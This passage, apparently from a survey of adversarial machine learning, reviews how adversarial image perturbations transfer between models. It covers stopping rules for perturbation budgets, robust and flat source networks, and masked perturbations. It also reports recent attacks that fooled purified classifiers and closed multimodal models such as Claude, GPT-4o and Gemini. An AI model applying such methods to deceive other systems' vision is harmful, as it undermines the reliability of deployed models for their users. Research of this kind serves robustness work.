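With a maximum of 20 on the 0–255 scale and five stages, the budgets are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. After each stage, the attacker checks the probability that the validation model assigns to the true label. If it is below a threshold, the attack stops and returns the picture. Otherwise, the next stage continues from the current picture with the larger budget. If the probability never falls below the threshold, the attack returns the picture from the last stage.

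The attack stops based on a validation model that it has not fitted, so the stopping point doesn't depend on the quirks of the training models. The image has to cross the validation model's decision boundary, and a low threshold makes it cross by some margin.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang tested this on Inception-ResNet-v2 with 1,000 photographs, using three networks for training and three for validation. Their reward for small perturbations was 1 divided by the perturbation budget, averaged over the examples that fooled the target. The table compares fixed budgets with budgets chosen for each photograph, each at the setting with the highest product of error rate and reward.

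| Attack on the training models | Target error rate, fixed → per picture | Reward, fixed → per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 61.1% → 69.4% | 0.076 → 0.082 |
| Resizing and smoothed gradients | 57.3% → 67.9% | 0.110 → 0.118 |
| Resizing, smoothing and momentum | 63.9% → 69.4% | 0.115 → 0.136 |
| Resizing, smoothing and mixed-in pictures | 68.1% → 82.5% | 0.125 → 0.130 |

The last row comes from a later extension, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022). Its attack blends in parts of photographs from other classes before computing each gradient. Both the error rate and the reward went up in all four rows.

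The results show that the attack used small perturbations on many pictures and still fooled the target more often overall. The higher reward doesn't prove that the average perturbation was smaller, because unequal budgets score higher than equal ones with the same average. Suppose half the successful examples have a budget of 4 and half have 20. Their average reward is 0.15, the same as for a fixed budget of 6.7, although their average budget is 12.

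Another weakness of the test is that Liu, Zhang and Zhang chose the threshold by checking which value worked best on the target itself, which a real attacker might not be able to do. In a 2021 competition, however, they had no access to the target models and used a fixed threshold of 0.01. They came first out of 1,559 teams, and human judges rated the visual quality of their altered pictures 24% higher on average than the runner-up's.

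The extension also gives a rule for dividing the networks. If the training and validation models are too alike, the attack fools the validation models almost as soon as it fools the training models, and it stops too early. Liu, Zhang and Zhang therefore look for a split in which examples transfer poorly both from the training models to the validation models and among the models within each group. Splits that scored well on this rule generally gave better results on the target, with an average correlation of about 0.82 in absolute value.

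The small perturbations this method produces may well transfer as often as the large ones. That would not support the claim about perturbation size, because the stopping rule gives small budgets to the pictures that are easiest to transfer.

### Source models with widely shared weaknesses

Choosing a different source model can improve transfer without changing the perturbation size. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted adversarial examples on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in robustness, which was set by the maximum L2 norm of the adversarial examples used in training. Attacks on convolutional networks worked best when that maximum was 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is less than a third of the average L2 norm Carlini and Wagner needed to fool Inception v3.

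They altered 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of altered photographs to which each target model gave the chosen label.

| ResNet-50 source | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Trained against norms up to 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
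| Trained against norms up to 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The perturbation budget is the same throughout, so the improvement comes from better perturbation directions. It is largest for ViT and CLIP, the two vision transformers, which adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet rarely fool. Transfer to transformers is best from a somewhat more robust source model than transfer to convolutional networks, but beyond a certain point more robustness reduces transfer to both.

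To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered photographs so that the source's last internal layer responded to them as it did to a different photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between each target's last-layer responses to the two pictures. With VGG-16 as the target, the average was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source trained at a norm of 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained at a norm of 5. Ordinary networks apparently share few of their most fragile features. Slight robustness training makes the source rely less on these, so an attack has to change features that other networks also use. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust source ignores too many features, including fragile ones that ordinary targets still use. That would also explain why the heavily defended sources that Fenaux and colleagues tested did badly against ordinary targets.

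Training the source network against tiny perturbations removes some of the smallest changes that would fool it, and the adversarial examples that still fool it transfer better. This is evidence against the idea that the smallest perturbation finds a weakness that networks share.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) improved the source network by changing how its training ends. A network's weights are in a flat region of the training loss if small changes to them hardly affect the loss, and in a sharp region if small changes raise it steeply. Gubri and colleagues found that ordinary training first reaches a fairly flat region, where adversarial examples made on the network transfer best, and then moves into sharper regions, where transfer declines. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled other networks 71% of the time at the best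 point in training and 57% at the end.

Earlier researchers explained this decline by supposing that networks learn robust features before fragile ones. Gubri and colleagues trained networks on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly fragile ones. Stopping training early improved transfer in both cases, which the older explanation doesn't predict.

They then trained networks to stay in flat regions. In each training step, their method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Other researchers had already used this technique to improve accuracy, but Gubri and colleagues looked for flatness over a much wider area. This lowered the source's accuracy on ordinary pictures but raised its average transfer on CIFAR-10 to 86%. A plausible reason is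 that switching to another network is like making a large change to the source's weights, so an example that keeps working when those weights change is more likely to work on the other network too.

They tested several kinds of ResNet-50 source model on ImageNet at three perturbation budgets, using the basic iterative attack and 1,000 images that all ten target models labelled correctly. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over the ten targets.

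| Source and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source | 7 | 18 | 35 |
| Slightly robust source | 18 | 50 | 77 |
| Flat source | 25 | 49 | 69 |
| Flat source with random resizing | 42 | 73 | 87 |

Adversarial examples from the flat source at 4/255 transferred better than those from the ordinary source at 8/255 to every target, though only slightly better to ViT (4.0% against 3.7%). With random resizing added, 2/255 was enough to beat the ordinary attack at 8/255 on average and on seven of the ten targets.

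In every row, the success rate still rises with the size of the perturbation, so these results contradict the claim that smaller perturbations transfer better, for each kind of source. Transfer also depended on the type of target network. Even with a flat source and random resizing, perturbations with a budget of 4/255 fooled ViT on only 14% of pictures and Swin, another transformer, on 19%, compared with 95% for a separately trained ResNet-50.

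### Changing a smaller part of the picture

An attacker can also reduce a perturbation by limiting it to part of the picture. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) used an iterative sign attack with no size limit on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each pair of networks, they collected 2,000 examples that transferred. They then attacked the same pictures again, multiplying every step by a mask that allowed changes only in a central square, in a frame around the edge, or at randomly chosen pixels. The masks let about 17% to 45% of the pixels change.

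On average, 76% of the examples that had transferred without a mask still transferred with one, so this figure is not an ordinary transfer rate.

With the smallest central square, masking reduced the average L2 norm of the perturbations for all six pairs of networks, in one case from 6.8 to 3.5. But it increased the average L-infinity norm for all six, because the attack had to change the remaining pixels more. For VGG-16 examples tested on ResNet-50, the average L-infinity norm rose from 0.02 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all the masks, 43% of the examples had a lower L-infinity norm than their unmasked versions.

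The averages also leave out examples that stopped transferring. If those came from pictures that need large perturbations, the average would fall even if no perturbation had shrunk. Still, the position of the mask made a clear difference. The narrowest frame leaves about as many pixels free to change as the smallest square, yet its perturbations had a larger average L2 norm for every pair. The main object is usually near the centre, so this fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that the part of an L-BFGS perturbation on the object is mostly responsible for fooling the network.

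*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) applies a related idea to models that process images and text. The attack succeeded more often when it spent more of the perturbation budget on the parts of a picture that matter most for its meaning. In both papers, a perturbation with the same L2 norm or budget is more effective when it changes the right pixels.

### Transfer at small budgets in 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons use fairly large perturbations. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, for example, limits perturbations to 16/255 for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and calls this common practice. A few separate tests have used smaller limits, and their results depend mainly on how similar the source and target networks are and on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer.

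The highest rate comes from closely related systems. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports an average target error rate of 80.4% for examples with a budget of 4/255 on classifiers protected by a purifier, which cleans the picture before classification. The purifiers included simple filters, image compression and generative models that redraw the picture. The attack used plain PGD against one generative purifier. Such purifiers are partly random, so the attack averages the gradient over several runs to avoid fitting one random outcome.

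The test counted only pictures that every system had labelled correctly beforehand. But the source and target systems used the same classifier behind their purifiers, so the attacker already knew one of the target's two parts. The paper argues that this alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since examples built on weak purifiers did poorly against the strongest ones. Even so, 80.4% is weak evidence of how well such small perturbations transfer between unrelated networks. At this budget, most of the attacks tested almost never made the target system give a label the attacker had chosen.

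Commercial models that process images and text are a harder test. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, built targeted examples on three CLIP models together. Before each step, their attack weakens the part of the gradient that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, which earlier work had found to be mostly specific to the source models. It keeps the broader patterns, which other models are more likely to share. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 12.3 percentage points more often than M-Attack-V2 did, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison.

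All the attacks in the comparison had the same budget, so the gain came from a better direction, not a larger perturbation. The gain was smaller on OpenAI and Gemini models than on Anthropic's.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* tested perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and its own attack had some success at 4. On LLaVA, an openly available model, success rose with the budget for every attack compared. At 16, the paper's attack succeeded in 66% of cases, while most of the others levelled off at 40% to 50%. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the paper's attack succeeded in at most 20% of cases.

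In some settings, a small perturbation doesn't transfer at all. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) studied pictures that record many narrow bands of light instead of just red, green and blue. Examples with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) transferred on two collections of these pictures but not on a third, which shows farmland. The paper attributes this to the crops and soils looking very similar across the spectrum, which leads different networks to rely on different narrow bands. Their gradients then point in different directions, so a small step along one network's gradient barely moves the picture towards another's decision boundary. At a budget of 0.03, the farmland examples did transfer, and the paper's attack succeeded about 12% more often than the average of the methods it was compared with.
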